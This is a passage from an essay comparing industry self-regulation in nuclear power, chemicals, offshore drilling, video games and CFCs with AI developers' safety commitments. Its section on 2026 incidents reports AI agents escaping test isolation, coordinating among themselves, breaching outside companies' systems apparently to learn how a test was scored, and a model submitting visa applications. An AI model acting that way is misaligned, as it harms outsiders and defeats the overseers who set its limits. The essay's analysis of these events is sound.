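Tokyo Electric Power, which ran the plant, had reason to doubt this belief. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, but managers asked for more study and didn't build stronger defences. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara on the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear governance before the accident. In 2012 the company, which had told the public that a severe accident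 couldn't happen, admitted it had feared that new safeguards would suggest its existing plants were unsafe and would bring lawsuits and public opposition.

Fukushima is the best evidence in the nuclear record that belief in the hazard matters. The operators had peer reviewers and a strong interest in avoiding an accident, but reviewers who share an assumption with the people they review are unlikely to challenge it. Fukushima doesn't isolate the effect of belief, however, because Japan's regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power and so was less independent than the NRC. The two weaknesses probably reinforced each other, since a regulator with the same assumption has little reason to press for expensive defences.

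### What operators still dispute

Even American operators accept only part of what critics say about nuclear power. They agree that a reactor can melt down and that careless operation makes this more likely, but many people in the industry still dispute that small doses of radiation, like those plant workers and neighbours might receive, do measurable harm.

Regulators have traditionally assumed that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the radiation dose, with no safe level. Critics think that low doses do much less harm than this rule implies, or none. The dispute is hard to settle because any extra cancers would be few and would look like all the others. Robert Kehoe made a similar argument about lead, but the lead industry had paid for nearly all the research, whereas government and academic scientists have studied radiation independently for decades. In May 2025 President Trump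 ordered the NRC to reconsider its reliance on the rule.

Operators have greatly reduced workers' doses despite this dispute. The NRC requires them to keep doses low, so the reduction isn't a clear case of firms regulating a harm they deny. But it does show that firms can cooperate to prevent meltdowns without agreeing on every effect of radiation.

### What made cooperation cheap

Nuclear operators had several advantages that cigarette and social media companies lacked, and Ellis lists the main ones. Utilities served their own regions and competed little for customers, so a safer plant in Ohio took no business from one in Georgia. They used essentially the same technology and had no important trade secrets, so an inspector from another company could look at everything. Many utilities could also recover their costs through regulated prices, which meant customers paid for much of the extra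 safety.

INPO itself is cheap. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 per reactor. A 1,000-megawatt reactor would bring in $960,000 a day if its power sold for $40 per megawatt-hour, so the fee pays for itself if membership prevents one day of lost output a year. Repairs and training cost far more than the fee, but they also help keep a plant running.

After the reactor sales around 2000, half the plants had to compete on price. Their owners still stayed in INPO, and neither Hausman's study nor its critics' analysis found that safety got worse. Local monopolies may have made it easier for operators to start policing one another, but they may not have been essential to continuing it. Hausman thinks the new owners looked after their plants because an idle reactor lost them so much money. She expects that motive to weaken at a plant that is about to close, whose owner may skip repairs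 that would pay off only later.

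## Have industries accepted a hazard without regulating themselves, or regulated themselves without accepting it?

Nuclear operators accepted that a serious accident was possible and then began to police one another. Their history fits the claim that an industry must acknowledge a hazard before it will regulate itself, but can't prove that claim. Chemical makers and offshore drillers each had a disaster that nobody could deny, so their records help to show how much self-regulation acceptance alone produces. Video game makers denied that violent games harm children but set up age ratings anyway. DuPont disputed for years that its refrigerants were destroying the ozone layer, then changed its position twice in 18 months, and the timing of those changes suggests some of the reasons for them.

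### What Responsible Care asked of its members

The gas leak at Bhopal in December 1984 killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people, and no chemical company could say afterwards that its plants were harmless. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), quote the chairman of Union Carbide, which ran the plant: "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue". The large companies seem to have decided that publicity alone wouldn't be enough. *Policing Pollution* (1994) cites a 1990 American poll in which only the tobacco industry had a worse rating for public acceptability, and quotes an executive who said the companies couldn't just "advertise their way out of it".

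The American chemical makers' association adopted Responsible Care in October 1989. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but let each company set its own targets and assess its own progress each year. King and Lenox write in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could have met its duty to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. When they wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

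### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox studied about 1,500 chemical firms, of which 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. Members tended to be bigger and to make dirtier products, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with an estimate of what a plant of its size and type would normally emit. A plant that emitted 120 units when similar plants emitted 100 would count as a poor performer.

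By this measure, members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Its progress sped up after 1990, but members improved no faster than before the programme.

King and Lenox are cautious about their finding that members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for lasting differences between firms, although that test relied only on firms that joined or left after 1990. They are more confident that the programme didn't speed up its members' progress.

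Companies also chose whether to join, and one that joined because it was struggling to cut its pollution might have progressed slowly anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by looking at each company's other plants. For example, if Dow Chemical comes under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the programme costs it less, because it already has to make some of the improvements. That pressure doesn't directly affect Dow's plant in Louisiana, so researchers can use it to estimate how membership affected the Louisiana plant. This assumes that Dow doesn't copy the cleaner technology from New Jersey to Louisiana.

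Their working paper, which covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found no reduction in toxic air pollution per employee. The likely effect of membership was between a 2% fall and a 12% rise. The version they published in 2013, which covers 3,278 plants, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Because the estimate changed so much between versions, it is weak evidence that the programme made pollution worse, but neither version found that it helped.

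King and Lenox suggest that a voluntary code could make things worse because membership makes careless firms look like careful ones. A firm accused of causing damage can also point to the code as proof that it followed normal practice. Outsiders may then put less pressure on the firms that most need it.

### Why one firm's accident stopped hurting the others

Responsible Care did help the industry's reputation. Barnett and King examined 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal, and measured how other chemical companies' share prices moved over the five days after each one, adjusting for movements in the overall stock market. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms with plants in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of the programme, the loss was about 1.1%. After the programme began, the loss was negligible.

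Members were no better protected from the losses than non-members. When the company that had the accident was a member, the losses were smaller for every other company in the industry. Each member was in effect protecting its rivals, including non-members, from its own mistakes.

Barnett and King think communication is the likely reason. The programme's first code required companies to explain their risks to people living nearby, and members gave thousands of plant tours. One city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had the fears he once did. But Barnett and King didn't measure how much members communicated, so their results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

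These findings don't contradict the studies of pollution, because share prices after an explosion reflect what investors expect to happen to the rest of the industry, not how much plants emit in daily operation. A company can get better at reassuring its neighbours without cutting its emissions.

Investors may also have had good reason to be reassured. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used similar methods on 2,963 plants and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a drop of 69.3%. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme gave a much smaller estimate of 0.66. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but both estimates point to fewer accidents.

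Responsible Care probably made plants somewhat safer without making them cleaner. Bhopal had forced companies to accept that an accident could kill thousands of people. They had also promised to reduce their routine emissions, but it's less clear whether they accepted that these were making anyone ill. On that reading, members did more about the hazard they had fully acknowledged. Self-interest could also explain the pattern, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while a steady release of toxic gas mostly affects other people.

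### What outside auditors changed

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders". The programme's managers acted on some of the criticism. In 2002 its vice president said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member needed certification from an outside auditor.

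Third-party certification doesn't seem to have done much to reduce emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Accidents are rare, so a study can easily miss a modest improvement.

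One possible reason is that the auditors were certifying a management system. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for setting targets without asking whether the targets are any good. By contrast, in the invented example of the paint stripper makers, the laboratory tested the actual cans.

Responsible Care is evidence that acknowledging a hazard isn't enough to make self-regulation work, especially in the program's first decade, when members had acknowledged a great deal but faced no penalty for doing little. The evidence is weaker than people often assume, because accidents were the hazard members had most clearly acknowledged, and accidents probably fell. It doesn't count against the claim that acknowledgment is necessary.

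### Offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and released oil into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. The government then suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf, so companies uninvolved in the accident also had to stop work. Like nuclear operators after Three Mile Island, they learned that one firm's carelessness could shut down the others' operations.

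The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill called for a "fundamental transformation" of the industry's safety culture. It wanted oil companies to set up a safety institute like INPO, alongside stronger government oversight. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* lists what made the nuclear model hard to copy:

- The industry has many more companies.
- Rigs move from place to place, and a drilling operation may soon be over.
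- Companies use different technologies, and there can be more than one right way to drill a well.
- Agreements between competing oil companies raise antitrust concerns that regulated utilities mostly avoid.
- Companies worry that inspectors will expose commercial secrets.

The number of companies alone makes self-regulation daunting offshore. INPO had 26 member utilities when the commission studied it. WorkBoat's *Offshore safety culture reform must go further* reports about 75 companies operating offshore, 17 drilling contractors and more than 1,000 other contractors, some of them self-employed specialists.

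The commission also doubted that the industry's main trade association, the American Petroleum Institute (API), could do the job. API had written technical standards since 1924, but it worked by consensus and had a record of lobbying against stronger safety regulation. Oil Change International's *API is compromised says Deepwater report* quotes the commission calling API "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution in the industry". The commission considered the new body's separation from API essential.

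In 2011 API created the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation. Five years later, a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, repeated the commission's request for an independent body that did no lobbying. The National Academies' *Sustaining strong safety culture for offshore oil and gas operations* says the centre could become that body if it separated from API. The report also suggested making membership compulsory for every organisation working offshore. The centre's director replied that the centre had already put several of the recommended programmes in place, and told Oil & Gas Journal, "We'd love for everybody to be a member" (*Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*, 2016).

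By 2022 the centre's members accounted for about 75% of the hours worked offshore, according to a favourable article in World Oil (2022). Federal rules require offshore operators to have an audited safety management system, and the centre accredits the audit firms. This is a real function, but it depends on a government rule. A member could leave the centre and keep drilling, whereas a utility that left INPO would have to explain why to its insurer.

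Offshore work has become safer since 2010, but a later National Academies study found "little evidence" that companies were working together on safety culture, as Safety+Health reports. Several of the improvements that the National Academies list came from government, including a new federal agency for offshore safety, mandatory safety management systems and stricter well-control rules. The industry's clearest joint achievement was forming organisations that could cap a deepwater well after a blowout, although the commission warned that the first of these could contain "only the next Deepwater Horizon-type spill", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

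Oil companies could hardly deny that a blowout can kill, so they had acknowledged the hazard in the limited sense used here. But API rejected the suggestion that the whole industry had a problem. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports that API argued a single incident should not cast doubt on everyone else. This was a dispute about the size of the danger, and a company that blames BP alone has little reason to let its rivals inspect its rigs. The case is fairly good evidence that acknowledging a hazard isn't sufficient for self-regulation, and that agreeing a disaster was terrible is easier than agreeing it could have happened to anyone. Like Responsible Care, it doesn't refute the claim that acknowledgment is necessary.

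### Age ratings for games their makers called harmless

The video game industry is the best candidate for one that regulated a hazard it denied. In December 1993, US senators held hearings on violent games such as *Mortal Kombat*, in which players could tear out an opponent's heart. In early 1994, senators introduced a bill to create a federal ratings commission unless the industry set up its own credible rating system. Game companies responded by forming a trade association and, in September 1994, the Entertainment Software Rating Board.

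The companies had already seen that a firm could lose sales if it showed restraint and its rivals didn't. Nintendo had insisted on removing the blood from its version of *Mortal Kombat*, while Sega let players restore it with a code. Sega's version sold better, and Nintendo allowed blood in the sequel. A common rating system solved this problem for Nintendo because it applied to both companies. But it restricted who could buy violent games without making the games less violent.

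The board rates each game by age. A game rated M, for "Mature", is meant for people aged 17 and over. No federal law makes publishers submit their games or stops shops from selling M-rated games to children, so the system depends on console makers refusing unrated games and on shops checking ages.

For years the shops mostly didn't. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tested them by sending children aged 13 to 16 to shops and cinemas without an adult. The share who managed to buy the restricted product was:

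| Year of test | M-rated games | Cinema tickets for R-rated films | CDs with a parental warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% | 46% | 85% |
| 2003 | 69% | 36% | 83% |
| 2006 | 42% | 39% | 76% |
| 2008 | 20% | 35% | 56% |
| 2010–11 | 13% | 33% | 64% |
| 2012 | 13% | 24% | 47% |

In 2000, when tests of sales to children began, a child could buy a violent game as easily as a CD with explicit lyrics. The games' ratings board had already existed for six years, so labels alone had evidently done little to keep these games from children. By 2012, the games were harder for children to buy than the CDs.

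The biggest improvement came between 2003 and 2008, when large retailers were promising to check ages and several states were passing laws against selling violent games to minors. Publicity from the FTC's tests probably also helped. This fits the theory that firms restrain themselves to prevent legislation.

But the threat of legislation later faded as courts struck down the state laws one after another, and in June 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that California's violated the First Amendment. In the 2012 tests, a year after the ruling, children succeeded no more often than before, which may suggest that shops had not been checking ages only to prevent legislation. However, one year is a short time, and the shops had already trained their staff and programmed their tills, so continuing the checks cost them little.

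For M-rated games, the rule was probably only just costly enough to count as substantive. A shop that turns away a 15-year-old loses a sale, but the main customers for these games are adults, and a child can ask a parent to buy one. The board's strictest rating, "Adults Only", costs a publisher much more, because the big console makers don't allow such games on their machines and most large chains won't stock them. In 2007 the board gave that rating to *Manhunt 2*, a game about a murderous escape from an asylum. Its publisher postponed the release and toned down the violence to get an M. So the board could make a company change a product that the company considered harmless.

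The system therefore does reasonably well on the first three tests of substantive self-regulation. It imposes some cost, a government agency checked the results, and a publisher that misleads the board can face fines or a new rating. The fourth test, whether the hazard fell, is harder to judge. Children found it much harder to buy violent games on their own, but they could still play them at a friend's house. More importantly, researchers still disagree about whether the games do any harm, and if game makers were right that they do none, the ratings had no harm to reduce. Some studies link the games to aggressive behaviour, but the evidence that they cause serious violence is weak.

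For that reason, the case doesn't clearly refute the claim that acknowledgment is necessary, though it comes closer than any other case here. It does make a looser version of the claim hard to defend. Firms that deny a hazard can set up a rule with real checks and penalties when a law is the likely alternative and most of their customers aren't affected. It also helps that a firm can support ratings without admitting a hazard, by saying that parents have a right to know what is in a game.

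Cigarette companies made a similar argument about adults and children in 1964, and their code achieved very little. One difference is that cigarette companies depended on people who started young, while a publisher can do good business selling violent games to adults who never played them as children.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Thomas Midgley, who led the research that put lead in gasoline, also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators in 1928. CFCs don't burn and aren't poisonous, so they were much safer in a kitchen than the gases they replaced. Manufacturers later used them in aerosol sprays, air conditioners and foam.

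In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that the stability of CFCs made them a threat to the ozone layer. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. Each chlorine atom survives the reactions that destroy ozone, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, so losing it means more skin cancer.

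DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, said the theory that they damaged the ozone layer was unproven. But in 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making the chemicals if reputable evidence showed they endangered health. Like Robert Kehoe's defence of leaded gasoline, this left the product on sale until somebody proved harm. But with CFCs, government and university scientists had the money and instruments to look for that harm.

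| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most aerosol sprays |
| About 1980 | DuPont winds down its search for substitutes |
| May 1985 | British scientists report a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica |
| September 1986 | DuPont supports an international limit on CFCs |
| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, which will halve CFC use by the end of the century |
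| 4 March 1988 | DuPont's chairman tells three senators that the evidence doesn't call for drastic cuts |
| 15 March 1988 | A NASA-led panel reports that ozone has also fallen over the northern hemisphere |
| 24 March 1988 | DuPont says it will phase out CFCs altogether |

Expected regulation and the prospect of substitutes explain the change in 1986 better than the evidence does. Scientists hadn't yet established what was causing the ozone loss over Antarctica, and DuPont still said that CFCs posed no immediate danger. But a lawsuit was pushing the Environmental Protection Agency towards new rules, and DuPont had reason to fear a repeat of 1978, when American producers lost the aerosol market at home while European producers kept theirs. An international limit would bind its competitors too.

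Substitutes made such a limit more attractive to DuPont. The company thought it could have them ready in about five years, but they would cost several times as much as CFCs, and no customer would pay more while CFCs were freely available. A limit would create a market for the substitutes, and DuPont, with its large research budget, stood to do well in that market.

Scientific evidence is a much more plausible explanation for DuPont's 1988 announcement. Less than three weeks passed between the chairman's letter and the announcement, and in that time no new law took effect and the substitutes didn't become cheaper. The main change was the panel's finding that ozone over the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere, where most of DuPont's customers lived, had fallen by between 1.7% and 3% since 1969, along with its conclusion that CFCs were the main cause of the loss over Antarctica.

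But the panel's report also made a stricter treaty very likely, so a company that cared only about future regulation might have made the same announcement. DuPont had also publicly promised to respond to evidence, and the senators had just reminded it of that promise. And it could afford the decision, because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and the Montreal Protocol had already committed governments to halving that market. New evidence persuaded DuPont to give up the rest of a small business that it expected to replace, but we can't tell whether such evidence would have persuaded a cigarette company to give up cigarettes.

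DuPont supported a limit on CFCs before it accepted the hazard, but it was asking governments to set the rule. Self-regulation would have meant agreeing on a limit with its rivals, so the case doesn't refute the claim that acknowledgment is necessary for self-regulation. Acknowledgment also wasn't enough to stop production. DuPont kept making CFCs for the American market into the 1990s, and governments brought the treaty's deadlines forward until production for most uses in rich countries ended at the end of 1995.

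One group of firms that used CFCs did act together. In 1988, under pressure from environmental groups, American makers of foam food packaging agreed to stop using the most harmful CFCs by the end of the year. They already had a substitute, a related chemical that does about a twentieth as much damage to ozone.

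## Which AI developers dispute catastrophic risk, and what have they agreed to do together?

AI companies argue with each other about the hazard as well as with outside critics, whereas game makers and refrigerant makers argued mostly with outsiders. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips to their companies and rivals, has called talk of extinction "complete nonsense", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). In September 2026 Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the same safety agreement.

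Catastrophic AI risk means the risk that AI causes mass casualties or escapes human control. Neither has happened, so the companies are arguing about a forecast. They disagree about four things:

- **Extinction.** Could AI wipe out humanity at all? This is a dispute about whether the harm exists.
- **Loss of control.** Could an AI system slip out of its makers' control? This is a dispute about the cause, since people could also bring about a catastrophe by misusing an obedient system.
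- **Timing.** How soon could it happen? This is part of the dispute about size, because a distant danger calls for less action today.
- **Rules.** Who should write them? A company can dispute this and accept everything else.

### Where each company stands

The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI accept that AI could cause extinction. In 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that some people thought the gravest risks were fictitious, but that it would "operate as if these risks are existential". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has often put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 20%. These figures are personal guesses that no one can reliably calculate, but they are high enough to count as acknowledging the risk.

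Huang rejects the extinction argument outright. Aidan Gomez of Cohere told the *Guardian* in 2023 that doomsday scenarios were a distraction from harms AI could already do. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that the idea that AI threatens humanity was "complete B.S." He left Meta in 2025. In a letter on "personal superintelligence" that year, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the technology would raise new safety concerns, but he didn't adopt the extinction argument.

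More companies accept that they could lose control of an AI system. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) lists advanced autonomy among the abilities the company watches for, along with helping people make weapons and hack. Meta's first safety framework, also from 2025, covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons, but by April 2026 Meta was also testing a new model for loss of control.

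Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Huang all expect very powerful AI soon, but Zuckerberg and Huang are much less worried about it than Hassabis is. When Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day in August 2026, he wrote that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human thinking, felt "close at hand", according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). Zuckerberg's 2025 letter described superintelligence, AI that surpasses people, as "now in sight". Huang said at Stanford in 2024 that AI might pass any human test within five years.

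The companies divide differently over rules. Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to his largest rivals writing them. Zuckerberg's objection is milder. In September 2026 he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and that each company could decide for itself when to hold back. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

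| Company | Does it accept that AI could cause a catastrophe? | What does it want done about rules? | Did it sign the September agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, including extinction | Coordinated testing and a slower pace | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes, including extinction | National and international standards | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, including extinction | International standards | Yes, through Google |
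| xAI | Yes, including extinction, according to Musk | Musk backs a slower pace | Yes |
| Meta | Partly: weapons, hacking and loss of control | Industry standards without a joint slowdown | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes: two of its senior executives signed the 2023 statement | Has its own framework and belongs to an industry forum | No |
| Cohere | Calls the debate about doomsday a distraction | Guardrails that its biggest rivals don't write | No |
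| Nvidia | Huang rejects extinction | Huang has criticised rivals who ask for regulation | Yes |

The table treats a chief executive's statements as the company's position, which is only roughly right. Huang resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), so he speaks for the company again. At Google, Hassabis no longer manages the people who build its main models, and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, signed the September agreement.

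### Firms that say their own product could kill everyone

Cigarette companies told the public that their product was safe while their own scientists had reason to think otherwise, and critics accused them of hiding the hazard. Several AI companies instead warn that the technology they continue to build could kill everyone, and critics often accuse them of exaggerating.

These critics say the warnings are good for business because they advertise how powerful the companies' products are. Warnings may also persuade governments to adopt rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones can't. The Straits Times reports that Gomez has raised the possibility of a "cartel" in response to the plan by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a joint standards body. Huang said in 2025 that Amodei considered AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. That October David Sacks, who was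 then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

The worry about small companies makes sense whatever the motive. If testing and auditing cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with $200 million would spend 10%. If the largest companies also decide which tests count, they can choose ones they already run.

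Amodei called Huang's claim an "outrageous lie" and said he had never argued that Anthropic alone should build the technology. In reply to Sacks, he pointed to Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law whose main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company trying to burden start-ups would be unlikely to support that exemption, though the law could still burden a mid-sized rival above the threshold.

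Altman and Musk also warned of the hazard before there was a market to protect, which counts against the idea that the companies invented it to defend their sales. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Musk was giving similar warnings in 2014. Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, and it had no commercial product for years.

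A sincere belief can still be profitable. Amodei may be right about the danger, and Gomez may also be right that three large companies shouldn't write the rules. The charge of seeking advantage bears more on who should control a standards body than on whether AI is dangerous.

Public warnings also create a legal risk for the companies that make them. If an AI system causes serious harm, the victims' lawyers will be able to cite those warnings to show that its maker foresaw something of the kind. Cigarette companies had a strong legal reason to avoid such statements. AI companies have less reason to avoid them for now, because nobody can sue over a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

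### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test used agents, which are AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose of the attack was to find out how the test was scored.

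Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, and reported a fourth hacking incident in September. In October a White House task force on AI held its first official meeting. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

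These incidents were far from catastrophic, but AI systems had acted outside the limits their makers set and harmed outsiders. That made it harder to describe every form of lost control as science fiction.

On 12 September Amodei called for companies to slow the development of the most capable models. Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed him, The Straits Times reports. Later that month Altman told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. All four had said for years that AI was dangerous, but they were now willing to support more restraint in public. Musk had also supported restraint in 2023, when he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause.

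The companies that doubted the extinction argument changed their positions less. Zuckerberg still saw no need for a joint slowdown, and Huang doesn't seem to have softened his view of extinction risk. But Meta and Nvidia both accepted new controls at the end of September. The incidents apparently did more to get companies to agree on precautions than to settle their dispute about how severe the harm could be.

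Pressure from Washington may explain some of this. The leaders of the task force warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". One of them, Emil Michael, is to develop a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the task force also plans a study of AI risk, which Sacks will lead. But according to a White House account, the task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

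### A forum and a set of promises

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, the oldest of the joint bodies, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum supports safety research and publishes descriptions of good practice. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying capabilities.

The forum does badly on the four tests of substantive self-regulation. Members pay for its staff and research, but no rule requires them to delay a model or give up a sale. Outsiders can't see whether a member follows the forum's advice, and the forum has announced no penalty for ignoring it. Sharing information about a weakness could well prevent harm, but nobody has measured whether it has. The forum seems to be mainly a place to exchange knowledge and is unlikely to discipline anyone.

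The companies promised more at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, which the British and South Korean governments hosted. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Cohere. Four others, Nvidia among them, signed later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to do the following:

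1. Assess the serious risks of its most capable models before and during their use.
2. Set thresholds at which those risks would become intolerable.
3. Explain how it would keep the risks below its thresholds.
4. Refrain from developing or deploying a model if it couldn't do so.

Keeping the last promise might require a company to abandon a model that had cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. But each company sets its own thresholds, much as each member of Responsible Care chose its own targets. A company that expects no catastrophe can set a threshold it never expects to reach, and so sign without worrying about the cost. This may explain why companies with such different views made the same promise.

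Checks on compliance have also been weak. In 2025 METR found that twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks. xAI published only a draft by the summit, missed its own deadline for a final version and finished it that August. In the same month, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety details about the model. Google said it was keeping its commitments. No organization had the authority to decide who was right, and the only consequence for Google was criticism.

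The Seoul commitments are therefore symbolic by the four tests. They did lead more companies to write down what they would consider too dangerous, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit. Outsiders can now cite a company's own threshold when they question its decisions.

King Charles III launched a newer statement, the Dumfries House Principles, at a Buckingham Palace reception on 4 December 2026, with executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon present. Under the principles, developers and the businesses that use their models should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). This partly addresses who must act, but companies can still disagree about which harms are foreseeable, as Huang and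 Amodei do. The principles aren't meant to shape future regulation, and attending the reception doesn't bind a company to them.

### The planned Standards Authority

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a body with a more demanding job, which they tentatively call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They were discussing it before Amodei's September appeal, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. The outlet's later article, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, reports that they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No launch had been confirmed by early December.

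The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The founders modeled it on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory body, but they now plan to go ahead without the government oversight that FINRA has.

They had wanted that oversight at first, but their plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Their wish for oversight is some evidence against the cartel charge, since companies that only wanted to fix the rules among themselves wouldn't usually ask to be supervised. It doesn't disprove the charge, because official backing can also make it harder for a smaller rival to stay outside.

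The authority's rules could be expensive to follow. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $300 million a month, and the required tests take two months longer than the developer's own. The delay costs $600 million if customers buy from a rival in the meantime. A developer outside the authority could release its model without the delay and win some of those customers. If the founders want a strict standard, they will need either most of their competitors to join or some way to make customers prefer members, such as a certificate that large buyers insist on.

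The founders have not said what the authority could do to a member that released a model without the tests or failed to report an incident. Without knowing that, it is impossible to tell whether the authority will be effective. It could have most of the right parts and still fail because it doesn't penalise violations. Critics of AI self-regulation that September included Bill Gates, who said it wasn't enough, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive.

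### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The executives were Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. That is weak evidence of his view of the hazard, since Microsoft had already made similar promises in Seoul.

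The Accord is one page long and covers four layers of control within each company:

1. Technical controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, especially in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical threats. They should also ensure that it doesn't hack into other systems or gain access to them unintentionally.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
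3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses them too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives the reports.

Employees who depend on a model's release may be tempted to play down a problem. With an outside auditor and a committee of directors, at least two more groups might notice it. But this safeguard depends on what the auditor looks for. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord has no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The signatories agreed only to meet regularly to develop standards.

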